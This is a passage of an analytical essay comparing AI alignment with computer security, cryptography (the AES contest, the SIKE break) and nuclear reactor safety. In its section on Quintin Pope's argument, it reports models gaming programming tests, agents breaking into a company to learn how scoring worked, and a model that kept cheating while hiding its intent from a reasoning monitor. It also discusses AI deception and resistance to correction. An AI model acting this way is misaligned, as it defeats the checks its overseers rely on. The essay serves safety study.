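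In the same dialogue, Yudkowsky applies the idea to an AI left running overnight. Someone had told him it was unlikely to improve dangerously fast, and he replied that programmers shouldn't have to guess. They could make the system measure its own improvement and suspend itself after a set amount until a person approved, which would be safe whether the improvement took a month or a millisecond. They could also let it use only methods they had approved, instead of any method they hadn't forbidden. The programmers in the smiles story did the reverse when they banned heroin and allowed everything else.

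This design removes an assumption about speed, but it still assumes that the AI will suspend itself when it should, which is the off-switch problem again. Yudkowsky granted that the mechanism might fail because of some other mistake, but he preferred that risk to a system that causes harm even when it works as intended.

### Multiplying the odds

In the second dialogue, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, Amber has invested in a company building drones to buy and sell goods in countries with poor markets. Its head, Mr. Topaz, plans to think about security once he has a working prototype. When Amber worries that people will trick the drones out of money, he answers that of course nobody will program them to give money away. Amber hopes a few tips from Coral could raise the chance of a secure product from 0% to 10%.

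Coral replies that help of this kind multiplies the odds of success and does not add percentage points. If the chance of success is p, the odds are p/(1 − p). Let x be the natural logarithm of the odds. Then

p = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

This is the logistic curve, which is nearly flat at both ends and steep in the middle. Multiplying a project's odds by k moves it ln k along the horizontal axis, wherever it started. Coral supposes that Topaz's odds are 1,000,000 to 1 against and that good advice would make them five times better. The table shows what the same fivefold improvement does for other projects.

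| Chance before | Odds before (for : against) | Odds after | Chance after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001% | 1 : 1,000,000 | 1 : 200,000 | 0.0005% |
| 1% | 1 : 99 | 5 : 99 | 4.8% |
| 15% | 15 : 85 | 75 : 85 | 47% |
| 50% | 1 : 1 | 5 : 1 | 83% |
| 90% | 9 : 1 | 45 : 1 | 98% |

Topaz gains almost nothing, while a project that starts at 15% gains 32 percentage points. Coral concludes that a novel project needs a founder with a security mindset, because an adviser with little authority will lose most of the arguments. She also expects security to add at least two years or 50% to the development time, whichever is less. That is a fictional character's guess, but it is not far from the 30% by which reviewers thought NASA had underfunded its two lost Mars craft.

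The formula only restates a change in probability as a change in odds. The pessimism comes from claiming that the same help multiplies the odds by about the same factor at every starting point, and that projects like Topaz's start near one in a million. The dialogue offers little evidence for either claim. One reader asked whether Coral could make a million predictions like this and be wrong only once. If Topaz's real chance were 1%, the advice would add nearly four percentage points, which would matter a great deal for a project that might endanger everyone.

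### Whether the skill is rare, and when it pays

The dialogues treat security mindset as a talent that many good programmers will never acquire. A commenter who had recently taken a university course in computer security doubted this, and thought that ordinary paranoia and its deeper version lay on a continuum. The commenter noted that the exam marks formed a single cluster, whereas one would expect two if people either had the talent or lacked it. One class is weak evidence, but the commenter also offered a plausible alternative explanation for insecure software, that companies rarely reward anyone for preventing a breach. One of the commenter's former employers had hired expensive consultants after losing users' data, then neglected a basic step that would have prevented a repeat.

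In a comment on the second dialogue, another reader described a medical equipment company that became reasonably good at security. It sent a trusted employee to training courses and hackers' conferences for several years, until he could judge which specialists to hire. This counts against Coral's claim that people without security skill can hardly ever recognise it in others.

The commenter who had taken the course also objected to Coral's scorn for websites that require a capital letter and a number in each password instead of measuring entropy. A website can't measure entropy, because it depends on how the user chose the password. For example, "aaaaaaaaaa" is one of about 7 × 10³⁵ possible results when someone picks at random from all strings of 6 to 20 letters and digits.

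Another objection, about cost, came from a reader who had worked for a firm that advised companies on fraud. The reader wrote that banks lose money to fraud every year, treat the loss as a small expense, and spend much less on prevention than security experts would like. The reader argued that if this were a serious mistake, the financial system should be about to collapse.

Coral doesn't think every organisation needs a security mindset, though this is a good reply to anyone who does. She says that fixing bugs as they appear is probably the right policy for software that can't destroy anything important. Fraud meets that condition because each theft is small compared with the bank, the bank can refund the customer, and what it learns from this month's thefts improves next month's checks. Whether AI developers can work the same way depends on whether their worst failures would be as small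 and reversible as card fraud.

Several readers wondered why Coral never suggests a simpler remedy, which is for the company to build an isolated copy of its drone system and pay strangers to break it. That would expose the design to a real search for flaws. Someone answered that companies often refuse to pay for flaws their managers consider trivial. Cryptographers have gone much further, and expect strangers to attack every serious design before anyone relies on it.

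### Why cryptographers publish their designs

The cryptographer Bruce Schneier has long warned that anyone can invent a cipher they can't break themselves. The hard part is inventing one that nobody else can break after years of trying. Philip Zimmermann, who later wrote the encryption program PGP, devised a scheme in college in the 1970s that he thought would defeat any government. Years afterwards, he found the same scheme in introductory textbooks as a codebreaking homework exercise.

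Cryptographers also follow Auguste Kerckhoffs's 1883 rule that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. The designers of such a system lose little by publishing its design, and they gain the help of everyone who tries to break it.

Cryptographers need this help because they claim that a design will withstand every attack an opponent has the resources to carry out, whereas a bridge builder has to find a design that withstands known loads. No number of failed attacks can prove a claim about all attacks, but the claim becomes more credible when the people who failed were skilled and wanted to succeed.

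Complexity doesn't help much either. The German Enigma machine scrambled letters with a set of rotating wheels, and in the 1920s its makers added a reflector that sent each letter back through the wheels. This doubled the scrambling and let the same setting encrypt and decrypt, but it also meant that the machine could never encrypt a letter as itself. Codebreakers who guessed that a message contained a certain phrase could slide the phrase along the encrypted text and rule out any position where a letter matched. For a 20-letter phrase, this eliminates more than half of the wrong positions.

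Yudkowsky asked alignment researchers to adopt similar habits, which he called the AI safety mindset. He wanted them to presume that every proposal, including their own, is flawed until it has survived a sustained attack. MIRI asked new researchers to write a short program that would do something useful on a computer of unlimited power or, failing that, one that would destroy the world. Senior colleagues then argued about what the program would really do.

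His favourite case was AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical definition of an ideal agent that maximises a reward signal. Hutter pictured people training the agent by controlling this signal. Nick Hay, one of his students, pointed out that AIXI would score higher by taking control of the signal. Because Hutter had specified AIXI completely, nobody could reply that he had meant something else. The method works best on designs that fit on a page, such as ciphers, and trained neural networks are too large for that.

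### What a proof covers

Cryptography uses more mathematics than most engineering, and some of its proofs are very strong. The clearest is for the one-time pad, which adds a secret random number from a key to each character of a message. If the key is truly random, as long as the message and never reused, an eavesdropper learns nothing except the message's length, however much computing power they have. Claude Shannon published the proof in 1949.

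During the Second World War, a Soviet factory printed some pages of its pads twice. If two messages, m₁ and m₂, are encrypted with the same key k, an eavesdropper can subtract m₂ + k from m₁ + k to get m₁ − m₂, which doesn't depend on the key. American codebreakers used the repeated pages to read parts of thousands of Soviet messages. Shannon's proof was correct, but it didn't apply to these messages because it requires that each key be used only once.

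The ciphers that encrypt most everyday traffic have no such proof, and people trust them because years of attacks have failed. Weaker proofs are common for public-key methods, which let two computers agree on a secret key over an open line. A typical proof, which cryptographers call a reduction, shows that anyone who could break the method could also solve some mathematical problem, often one closely related to finding the prime factors of a very large number. The method is then secure if the problem is hard. Nobody has proved that factoring and similar problems are hard, but people believe they are because able mathematicians have looked for fast methods and haven't found any.

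These proofs also don't cover the machine that runs the cipher. In June 2022, researchers showed that they could extract keys from a remote server by timing its replies, because its processor's speed varied slightly with the numbers it was handling. They demonstrated this on SIKE, a cipher in which someone found a much worse problem weeks later.

### The contest for AES

The best example of this system working is the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), which now protects most internet traffic. Its predecessor, a US government standard from 1977, had 56-bit keys. By July 1998, a campaign group had built a machine for less than $250,000 that found such a key in 56 hours by trying keys one after another.

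The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had already invited cryptographers worldwide to propose a replacement. It accepted fifteen designs in August 1998, and their designers published them in full. During the first conference, several rival cryptographers, including Schneier, wrote out an attack on MAGENTA, Deutsche Telekom's entry. NIST reduced the field to five in 1999. Each remaining team had a reason to look for weaknesses in the others' designs, but nobody broke any of the five. In October 2000, NIST chose Rijndael, by the Belgians Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen, largely for its speed and simplicity.

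AES repeats the same scrambling procedure ten times when it uses a 128-bit key. Cryptanalysts, the people who try to break ciphers, attack versions with fewer rounds to see how much margin the full version has. When NIST chose the cipher, the best attacks reached seven rounds, and no attack of that kind has gone further since. In 2011, researchers found an attack on all ten rounds that needs about 2¹²⁶ steps, compared with 2¹²⁸ for trying every key. A computer doing a trillion steps a second would still need more than 10¹⁸ years to carry it out.

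This is a form of testing on a weaker version, which Yudkowsky's barrel argument warns against. It works better here because cryptanalysts weaken the cipher and keep the attackers at full strength. When AI developers test a weak system, the search is weak. To copy the cryptanalysts, they would have to run their strongest search against deliberately weakened safeguards and see how far the safeguards could be weakened before they failed. Developers still couldn't learn from this how the safeguards would hold up against a stronger search than any they could run.

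### SIKE

In 2016, NIST began another contest, this time for methods that would resist quantum computers, which could in principle factor large numbers quickly. One entry was SIKE, based on SIDH, a method for agreeing on a secret key that David Jao and Luca De Feo had published in 2011.

SIDH uses elliptic curves, equations whose solutions, called points, can be added together by a fixed rule. Maps between curves that preserve this addition are called isogenies. Two people, Alice and Bob, start from the same public curve. Each follows a secret route, a chain of isogenies, to a new curve, and they tell each other their new curves. Each then repeats their own route from the other's curve. They arrive at equivalent curves, which give them a shared secret. An eavesdropper knows the starting curve and the two published ones but not the routes.

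For Bob to repeat his route from Alice's curve, Alice also has to publish where her route sends certain points of the starting curve, and Bob does the same for her. The eavesdropper sees this information too.

In a talk, Castryck and Decru (2023) listed what people knew beforehand. The best general attack on an ordinary computer needed about p^(1/4) steps, where p is a prime number that sets the size of the system. The smallest version of SIKE uses a 434-bit p, so the attack would take about 2¹⁰⁸ steps. Other attacks had worked on unusual variants or on careless use. In 2021 the cryptographer Craig Costello published a paper arguing for SIKE on the basis of a decade of study, and on 5 July 2022 NIST advanced SIKE to the fourth round.

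Twenty-five days later, Castryck and Decru broke SIKE with the attack in *An Efficient Key Recovery Attack on SIDH*. Doge Protocol (2022), in *Key recovery attack on SIDH*, a post to NIST's public forum that day, relayed that their program had broken the smallest version in about 62 minutes on a single processor core. Sutherland (2022), in *Castryck-Decru attack on SIKE SIDH*, gave times of about 2, 8 and 20 hours for the larger versions. Schneier (2022), in *SIKE Broken*, wrote that SIKE had been broken "really badly".

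The attack used the extra points and a theorem that Ernst Kani published in 1997. The theorem describes when two elliptic curves, glued together into a more complicated object, will split into two curves again. The attacker guesses the first part of Bob's route and uses the published points to glue the matching curves together. The object splits if the guess is right and almost certainly doesn't otherwise. So the attacker can confirm the route a piece at a time, like someone opening a combination lock that clicks at each correct digit.

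The attack on SIKE didn't refute its security proof. The proof showed that breaking SIKE required finding the route when the extra points are known, which turned out to be easy. Finding a route between two curves without the points still appears to be hard. Feisty Duck's newsletter article *The End of SIDH and SIKE* notes that CSIDH, another isogeny-based method, survived. CSIDH doesn't publish such points. This is close to what Coral recommends, since it avoids the additional assumption that the attack on SIKE exploited.

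Because Castryck and Decru published their program, outsiders could check it almost immediately. By 8 August, Giacomo Pope (2022) had described a free-software version in *Implementing the Castryck-Decru SIDH Key Recovery Attack in SageMath*. In *The Castryck-Decru Attack on SIDH*, Asecuritysite (2022) hoped that a change to the scheme might rescue it, and thought it better in any case to learn of a break before real systems depended on the scheme. Within weeks, other mathematicians had extended the attack to any starting curve, which ended most of that hope.

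The process caught the flaw in SIKE before anyone adopted it as a standard, which can be seen as a success. But Kani's theorem was already 14 years old when Jao and De Feo published SIDH, and specialists took another 11 years to connect the two. Fifteen schemes reached NIST's third round in 2020, and in 2022, after more than four years of public scrutiny, cryptographers completely broke at least two of them, SIKE and a signature scheme called Rainbow. A failure rate of around one in eight would be alarming if people had to trust one such scheme with no chance to replace it.

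NIST avoided depending on one mathematical idea. Packet Storm's *Post Quantum Encryption Contender Is Taken Out By Single Core PC* reports that the attack had no effect on the four schemes NIST had already selected, which use entirely different mathematics from the scheme it broke. One of the four relies only on hash functions, and NIST chose it partly in case the mathematics behind the other three failed.

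### Replacing a cipher and recovering a secret

When someone breaks a cipher, its users can switch to another. In the terms used for rockets and probes, cryptographers can do a lot of testing before use and can make repeat attempts. But they can't take back messages that an eavesdropper has already recorded. The Soviet Union could stop reusing its pads, but American codebreakers kept working through the old messages until 1980.

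An eavesdropper can store encrypted messages now and read them in twenty years, so people are replacing their encryption before quantum computers can break it. A medical record or the name of an informant may still matter then, but this morning's login code won't. The harm from a break therefore depends on how long the information has to stay secret.

Engineers can plan for this. When Google and the internet company Cloudflare tested SIKE on real connections in 2019, they combined it with a well-established method, so an eavesdropper would have to break both. Anyone who recorded that traffic still can't read it with the 2022 attack. The two methods rested on different mathematics and each was meant to be sufficient alone, unlike the piled-up weak defences that Coral warns against.

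AI developers are in a similar position. They can replace a faulty model, as users can change ciphers, but they can't withdraw copies that someone has already taken or undo what the model did while it was running. The MIRI argument concerns failures that can't be reversed, and cryptographers can only deal with failures of that kind by preventing them.

### Whether training has an attacker

Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher who put the chance of an AI catastrophe at about 5%, rejected the comparison in 2023. He argued that when people train an AI to have good values, usually nobody is trying to defeat the training.

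He illustrated this with a method that works 99% of the time. In computer security, a defence that blocks 99% of new attacks will soon block almost none, because attackers learn to use the remaining 1%. A training method that produces good values 99% of the time, he argued, is very close to a full solution, because the training process won't change itself to defeat the method. He accepted that users try to trick chatbots into misbehaving, but he said that chatbots don't steer ordinary conversations towards the tricks that work on them.

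Pope also thought perfect resistance was the wrong standard. Enough pain or exhaustion could probably make any person act badly, but this doesn't mean that everyone has bad values. The standard should be whether a person or an AI tries to avoid such situations. He thought raising children was a better guide to alignment than computer security, and joked about a parenting book on how to provably ensure that your children have exactly the goals you intend.

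Pope and the MIRI writers both want to avoid creating a hostile intelligence, and Pope acknowledged that Yudkowsky simply thinks this is much harder. Pope is right that a misaligned AI that doesn't exist yet can't interfere with today's training.

The reply is the one Coral gives Amber, that selection is enough to exploit flaws without an enemy. Training adjusts a system towards whatever earns a high score, so it will tend to reinforce any behaviour that exploits a flaw in the scoring. The evidence for this has become much stronger since Pope wrote. In 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and the testing organisation METR all reported that language models rewarded for passing programming tests sometimes learned to cheat, for example by making a program exit before the tests could fail, or by altering the code that measured its speed. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking skills broke into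 the company Hugging Face, apparently to find out how the scoring worked.

One of OpenAI's experiments bears directly on Pope's 99%. The researchers had a second model read the first model's written reasoning, and penalised the first model when that reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. After enough of this training, the model still cheated but no longer wrote down that it meant to. Training had favoured whatever still scored well, including cheating that the monitor missed, even though nobody had designed an opponent to defeat the monitor. In this case, an initially good defence did become worse with training.

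Other results favour Pope. Many of the exploits were crude, and developers could often reduce them by fixing the test. Anthropic found that a model that learned to cheat on programming tasks also began to misbehave in unrelated ways, which is worrying. But this wider misbehaviour largely disappeared when the researchers added a sentence during training telling the model that cheating was acceptable in that setting. Such a small change would not stop a codebreaker. The result also suggests that what a model learns depends partly on how it interprets its training, as it does with a child.

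The parenting comparison is also imperfect, because children inherit brains that evolved for living among other people, and parents don't adjust those brains over millions of scored attempts. Pope would answer that language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing and so start much closer to human values than a blank program would. They may start closer, but that doesn't remove the pressure from later training on flawed tests.

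A 99% success rate may not be enough either if one failure could be final. If developers trained 100 dangerously capable systems and each had an independent 1% chance of going badly wrong, the chance that all of them would turn out well would be 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. But developers would reuse methods that had worked, so the failures probably wouldn't be independent. A method that was reliable for the first system might be reliable for most of the rest, so the true chance could be considerably higher.

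Pope's most useful observation may be that alignment researchers often have no clear test of whether an attack has worked. When Castryck and Decru recovered a SIKE key, everyone could see that they had succeeded, and Microsoft had offered $50,000 for solving a smaller puzzle of the same kind. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, an essay on LessWrong, argues that supervising an AI is fairly easy while a person can read a transcript of its work and spot problems, but becomes hard once the AI is smarter than its supervisors, because they have nothing reliable to check it against. Researchers who attack an alignment method may therefore be unable to learn from clear successes, as codebreakers can over years of attacking a cipher.

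## Nuclear reactors and calculation before the first run

Codebreakers can attack a cipher thousands of times before anyone relies on it, but the physicists who built the first nuclear reactor could not test it to failure, because a serious accident would have contaminated part of Chicago. Enrico Fermi's team ran the reactor successfully at the first attempt, on 2 December 1942, under the stands of a university sports ground. Their success may be the best precedent for using calculation to get a dangerous technology right the first time, but the MIRI writers have mostly used reactors as a warning.

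### What the MIRI writers took from reactors

Yudkowsky first used Fermi's reactor to argue that AI might improve very suddenly. In his chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), he recalled that the physicist Ernest Rutherford had dismissed atomic power as "moonshine" in 1933, nine years before the reactor first ran.

Physicists took years to build the pile, but once it worked, things happened at the speed of nuclear reactions. Yudkowsky concluded that the slow pace of AI research is little evidence of how fast a finished AI would change. The physicists had also added material steadily, yet the pile's behaviour changed abruptly when each fission began to cause an average of 1.0006 further fissions instead of 0.9994. Yudkowsky thought an AI that improves itself might cross a similar threshold.

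Eliezer Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* compares an AI strong enough to be useful for his purposes to a nuclear reactor core, which melts down unless people maintain the properties that control it. Such an AI could kill everyone, so its safety would depend on its design. The paper describes a weak system as "passively safe", like a sponge, because it can't do much.

The 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares also discusses speed, along with the narrow margin for error. According to Kraus's summary of the book, a nuclear reaction can escalate faster than people can respond, and a small change might likewise let a superintelligence escape its containment.

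### Prompt and delayed neutrons

When a uranium nucleus splits, it releases two or three neutrons. Some of them split other nuclei, while the rest escape or are absorbed without splitting anything. The multiplication factor, k, is the average number of neutrons from one fission that go on to cause another. A reaction that starts with N fissions will have about N × kⁿ fissions n generations later. It dies out if k is below 1 and grows exponentially if k is above 1.

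How fast a chain reaction grows also depends on the time between generations. According to Yudkowsky's chapter, every 100 fissions of uranium-235, the kind that does most of the splitting, release 242 "prompt" neutrons within about 0.0001 seconds. Another 1.58 "delayed" neutrons come from the decay of fission products, about 10 seconds later on average. Delayed neutrons are only 0.65% of the total, but they make reactors controllable.

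In Fermi's first run, k was 1.0006. Without the delayed neutrons, it would have been about 1.0006 × 0.9935, or 0.994, and the reaction would have died out. It could therefore grow only as fast as the delayed neutrons arrived. Averaged over all the neutrons, the time between generations was about

(242 × 0.0001 + 1.58 × 10) / 243.58 ≈ 0.065 seconds

At k = 1.0006, the reaction takes ln 2 / ln 1.0006, or about 1,155 generations, to double. Yudkowsky rounded the average time per generation up to 0.1 seconds, which gives a doubling time close to the two minutes Fermi's team observed. The table compares this with a pile that has the same k but doesn't depend on delayed neutrons.

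| Time between generations | Doubling time | Time to grow 16,000-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s (Yudkowsky's rounding) | 1.9 minutes | 27 minutes |
| 0.065 s (his own figures, averaged) | 1.25 minutes | 17.5 minutes |
| 0.0001 s (prompt neutrons only) | 0.12 seconds | 1.6 seconds |

Yudkowsky's figure for the lifetime of prompt neutrons fits a reactor that slows them with water. In a graphite pile like Fermi's, they last closer to a thousandth of a second, so the last row should read about 1.2 and 16 seconds. That would still have been too fast for a person to manage calmly.

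A reactor no longer depends on delayed neutrons once k passes about 1.0065, a condition called prompt criticality. Fermi used less than a tenth of the margin between k = 1 and that threshold. *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes the margin as the difference between a useful reactor and one that explodes. This is right, but the explosion would not resemble a bomb's. According to *Nuclear Reactions*, an online physics text, weapon designers work hard to hold the fuel together until the reaction has nearly finished. A runaway reactor tends to blow itself apart much earlier, which limits the energy it releases.

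### How Fermi predicted the threshold

The pile contained about 330 tonnes of graphite, to slow the neutrons, and 46 tonnes of uranium metal and oxide. Fermi's team had prepared by building smaller piles, about thirty by the usual count, none big enough to sustain a reaction.

Neutrons leak out through the surface of a pile, and a bigger pile loses a smaller share of them. A small pile will therefore always have k below 1, even if its mixture of uranium and graphite is good. Fermi needed to know k∞, the value k would have in an endless pile of the same mixture, where nothing could leak out. He placed a source of neutrons at the bottom of a square column and measured how quickly their number fell with height. In a column of width a, if the number falls by a factor of 2.718 over a height b, then

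1/b² = 2π²/a² − B², where B² = (k∞ − 1)/M²

Here M is a length that reflects how far neutrons travel before something absorbs them. A better mixture replaces more of the neutrons that leak out, so their number falls more slowly with height. Once Fermi had measured b, he could work out B, and the same theory gave the radius at which a sphere would just sustain a reaction:

R = π/B = πM/√(k∞ − 1)

The first such column, at Columbia University in 1941, gave a k∞ of 0.87, so no pile of that mixture would work at any size. By August 1942, purer materials and a better arrangement had raised it to about 1.04. With M at roughly 26 centimetres, the formula gives a radius of about 4 metres. The finished pile was a flattened ball a little smaller than this, because the team had obtained some uranium metal, a better fuel, and put it near the centre.

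Fermi's team checked the prediction as the pile grew. Uranium always releases a few neutrons by itself, and each starts a short chain whose average length is 1 + k + k² + …, or 1/(1 − k). The neutron count is about ten times its starting level when k is 0.9, a hundred times when k is 0.99 and a thousand times when k is 0.999. One divided by the count therefore falls towards zero as k approaches 1. The team plotted a version of this after adding layers and could see that the line would reach zero between layers 56 and 57.

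On the day of the first run, Fermi's team had withdrawn all but one of the control rods, wooden strips covered in cadmium, which absorbs neutrons. Fermi had the last rod pulled out in steps. Before each step he predicted where the radiation reading would level off, and each time he was right. At 11.30 am an automatic safety rod dropped because its trigger point was too low, and he sent everyone to lunch. At 3.25 pm he ordered the last control rod out another twelve inches and predicted that this time the reading would keep climbing. It did, and he let the reaction grow for 28 minutes, to about half a watt, before shutting it down.

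Yudkowsky has pointed out that someone who assumed that 57 layers would behave much like 56 could have caused a disaster. He is right, but anyone who knew what to plot could have seen the danger well in advance from measurements on the smaller piles. Fermi was like someone drawing from a second barrel, except that he had a theory that related it to the first. Neutrons split nuclei in the same way on both sides of the threshold, so he could measure the process safely below it and calculate what would happen above it. Newton's laws allowed similar calculations for the Moon missions, but Fermi could also measure how close he was to danger.

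### What the first run could not reveal

The Chicago pile had few of the safety measures people would now expect. According to the book's supplement, General Leslie Groves, who led the atomic bomb project, had ordered a building for it outside the city, but construction fell behind. Arthur Compton, the physicist in charge at the university, didn't ask its president for permission because the president would have had to refuse. High school dropouts waiting for the military draft stacked the bricks. James Conant, who oversaw much of America's wartime science, reportedly turned white when he heard about it.

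Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that understanding, not inspectors or rulebooks, kept the Chicago reactor safe, but this understates the precautions. Besides the automatic rod, the team had another that a man could release by cutting a rope with an axe, and three men stood above the pile, ready to pour cadmium solution over it. Fermi trusted his theory, but he also moved in small steps and prepared for the possibility that it was wrong.

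Yudkowsky and Soares accept that the calculation could have been wrong, and cite the American hydrogen bomb test Castle Bravo of 1954. Its designers expected only one of the bomb's two kinds of lithium to contribute much to the explosion, but both did, and the yield was about three times what they had planned. Yudkowsky and Soares also note in their supplement that Fermi avoided many complications of commercial reactors by stopping at low power.

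In September 1944, less than two years after Fermi's run, engineers started the first large reactor at Hanford, in Washington State, which was built to make plutonium for bombs. Within a day or so its power fell to zero, recovered, and fell again. The cause was xenon-135, a fission product that absorbs neutrons strongly and decays within hours. Fermi's run had been at too low a power to make a noticeable amount. Extra fuel could overcome the xenon, and there was room for it because engineers at the chemical company DuPont had insisted on about a third more fuel channels than the physicists' calculations required.

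In his 2008 chapter, Yudkowsky wrote that engineers make reliable predictions by choosing a design they can analyse and leaving a safety margin. Hanford is a good example of why the margin matters. The theory of k was correct, but calculations based on it couldn't account for a factor that engineers had left out.

### Chernobyl

Reactor 4 at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded during a safety test on 26 April 1986, although physicists had understood neutron multiplication for more than forty years.

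If the Chernobyl plant lost its outside electricity, its diesel generators would take about a minute to power the cooling pumps. The staff wanted to know whether a turbine could power the pumps while it slowed down. They planned to run the test at no less than 700 megawatts of heat, compared with 3,200 at full output. But grid controllers asked them to delay, and when the night shift reduced the power, it fell to about 30 megawatts. Xenon was building up in the reactor and absorbing neutrons, so the operators pulled out almost all of the 211 control rods to raise the power, but they reached only 200 megawatts.

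They had brought the reactor into a state where two features of its design became dangerous. In this type of reactor, graphite slows the neutrons, and the cooling water mainly absorbs them. When water boils, the steam absorbs fewer, so k rises. At high power, heating the fuel lowers k enough to outweigh this. At low power it doesn't, so extra heat produces more steam, which raises k and produces more heat.

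The other feature was a length of graphite below the neutron-absorbing part of each control rod. When operators inserted a fully withdrawn rod, the graphite first pushed water out of the bottom of its channel, which briefly raised k there. Nearly every rod was withdrawn when an operator pressed the emergency shutdown button about 36 seconds into the test, so this happened all over the core at once. Within seconds the power rose to perhaps ten times normal full output, and explosions destroyed the reactor.

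Yudkowsky and Soares wrote that Fermi would have been in trouble if something unexpected had raised k as his reaction grew. At Chernobyl, steam raised k. Nuclear engineers already knew steam could do this, and specialists starting up a similar reactor in Lithuania in 1983 had seen the emergency rods raise the power. The designers wrote to other plants about the rods but didn't change them, and the Chernobyl operators didn't understand the danger. At first, Soviet officials mostly blamed the operators. In 1992, advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency put much more of the blame on the design and on the failure to pass on what its designers knew.

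Designers could have calculated what the reactor would do in the state it reached that night, so the failure didn't come from a missing theory. But they hadn't made the design safe in that state, and the operators had no reason to think that the shutdown button could make things worse. Engineers then modified the other reactors of this type, and some ran for decades afterwards. They could make these changes because the accident, terrible as it was, left nearly everyone alive to learn from it.

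### Reactors that shut themselves down

The image of a core that melts down without constant upkeep fits Chernobyl better than it fits reactors in general. Engineers usually design a reactor so that k falls as the reactor heats up. In one that uses water to slow neutrons, for example, boiling leaves fewer slow neutrons to split uranium, which weakens the reaction.

Three weeks before the Chernobyl accident, engineers in Idaho tested this at full power. They disabled the automatic shutdown system of a small experimental reactor and shut off its cooling pumps. The fuel and coolant heated up, k dropped, and the reactor's power fell to a safe level without anyone intervening. Not every reactor is passively safe, however. At Fukushima in 2011, the reactors shut down as intended after an earthquake, but the tsunami that followed knocked out their cooling, and heat from decaying fission products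 melted three cores.

An AI equivalent of the Idaho reactor would become easier to correct as it moved away from what its developers intended. The off-switch problem suggests the opposite, because a more capable system has more ways to prevent a correction. If so, AI resembles the Chernobyl design, in which a departure from normal conditions made further departure more likely. But the off-switch problem is a theoretical result about systems that maximise a score, and the Idaho reactor shows that designers can sometimes choose whether a system counteracts or amplifies such departures.

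### A multiplication factor for AI

Yudkowsky raised the idea of a k for AI in *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, a November 2008 blog post, during a debate with the economist Robin Hanson. If each improvement an AI makes to itself leads to others, one could ask for the AI's "average neutron multiplication factor". He called the analogy inexact because neutrons all split nuclei in much the same way, but nobody can keep making the same improvement to the same line of code. The growth therefore wouldn't follow a smooth curve that anyone could calculate.

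A commenter under the post thought Hanson was more like Fermi than Yudkowsky was, because Hanson had a model and a prediction, while Yudkowsky was only warning that models can fail. Another replied that Hanson had drawn a rough line through a few historical events, whereas Fermi described a mechanism and checked its predictions. But this commenter agreed that Yudkowsky had no quantitative model either, so the story showed only that a sudden change was plausible, which seems a fair judgment of the 2008 argument.

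Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, renamed the subject "returns on cognitive reinvestment" and presented it as a set of open questions. Economists and AI forecasters have since tried to measure something similar, the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort behind it doubles. If AI systems did all the research, a number above 1 would mean that each doubling came faster than the last. Estimates for different kinds of software range from below 1 to above 1, and they depend on whether researchers would run short of computing power for experiments.

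Even a precise answer would describe how fast AI becomes more capable, not whether it has the right goals. The main danger in Fermi's pile was too many neutrons, so he could use one number to judge both whether the pile would work and whether it was safe.

An argument that the researcher Paul Christiano made in 2017 suggests something closer to a k for alignment. He suggested that an AI sufficiently willing to accept correction would help people find its remaining faults and try to make its successors at least as correctable. Suppose each generation of AI multiplies the errors in its predecessor's goals by a factor m. If m is 0.9, 35% of the original error remains after ten generations. If m is 1.1, the error grows 2.6-fold. Kraus's hope that each generation could help make the next one safe also depends on m being below 1.

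The MIRI writers expect the opposite. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky compared training a capable AI to accept correction with teaching a system that has mastered arithmetic to answer 555 when asked for 222 + 222. The system might give that answer on familiar problems, but he expects the exception to fail on new ones because it conflicts with everything else the system has learned. The two sides in effect disagree about whether m is above or below 1, and nobody can measure m because there is no agreed unit for errors in goals.

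### Predicting large models from small ones

AI developers use small systems to predict large ones. They train a series of small language models, plot each one's score at predicting text, and extend the curve to larger models. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had accurately predicted GPT-4's score from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power.

The forecast is impressive, but it is hard to tell from the score what a model will do. On a test of reasoning about bets in the same report, models had done worse as they grew larger, until GPT-4 reversed the trend. Researchers also found the curves by fitting data, whereas Fermi based his formulas on an account of what individual neutrons do, which gave him a reason to trust them beyond the sizes he had tested.

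Yudkowsky gave a further reason to expect such forecasts to miss the problems that matter most. He argued that, knowing nothing else, one might guess that deceiving the programmers is a typical alignment problem in how early it appears. About half of the other problems would then appear only after systems had begun to deceive, when tests are less trustworthy. He made clear that this was a guess. Neutrons don't pose this problem, because they don't behave differently when a pile is about to go critical, whereas an AI may behave differently once it has a real chance of escaping.

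Kraus objects to relying on these comparisons. He writes that historical analogies are informative but can suggest mistaken parallels, especially for a technology without a clear precedent. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that superintelligence would be harder to handle than nuclear weapons, which can't copy themselves, improve themselves or outthink people. Kraus answers that this is just another analogy, and that one could equally say nuclear weapons developed from lethal explosives, whereas AI has so far developed mostly from comparatively harmless chat assistants.

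His reply isn't very reassuring, since Fermi's small piles were harmless too. But he is right that an analogy can't show that AI has a threshold. A dialogue in the book's supplement, set in a world without Fermi, is meant to get around this problem. Simplicio sees no reason to stop stacking warm bricks while scientists disagree about where the danger begins. Salviati answers that their disagreement should worry him more, because it shows that they don't understand the bricks. But Salviati does have one piece of evidence that the process can run away, because the bricks' power jumps when people bring them together.

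Developers without such a theory could still copy part of Fermi's method. He announced what each step would do before he took it, so an error would probably have shown up while k was still below 1. An AI company could publish predictions of how its next model will behave, including how often it will try to deceive its testers, and stop if the model departs from them. This would work only while the model's behaviour in tests was a reliable guide to its behaviour elsewhere, which was not a concern with Fermi's pile.

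## Language models and learning from release

Nobody can calculate in advance what a large language model will do, as Fermi could for his nuclear pile. The companies that build these models rely instead on iterative deployment, which means releasing gradually stronger systems and learning from each. On this view, AI has no launch day comparable to a rocket's, because each model is only a little stronger than one people already use.

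### A series of small launches

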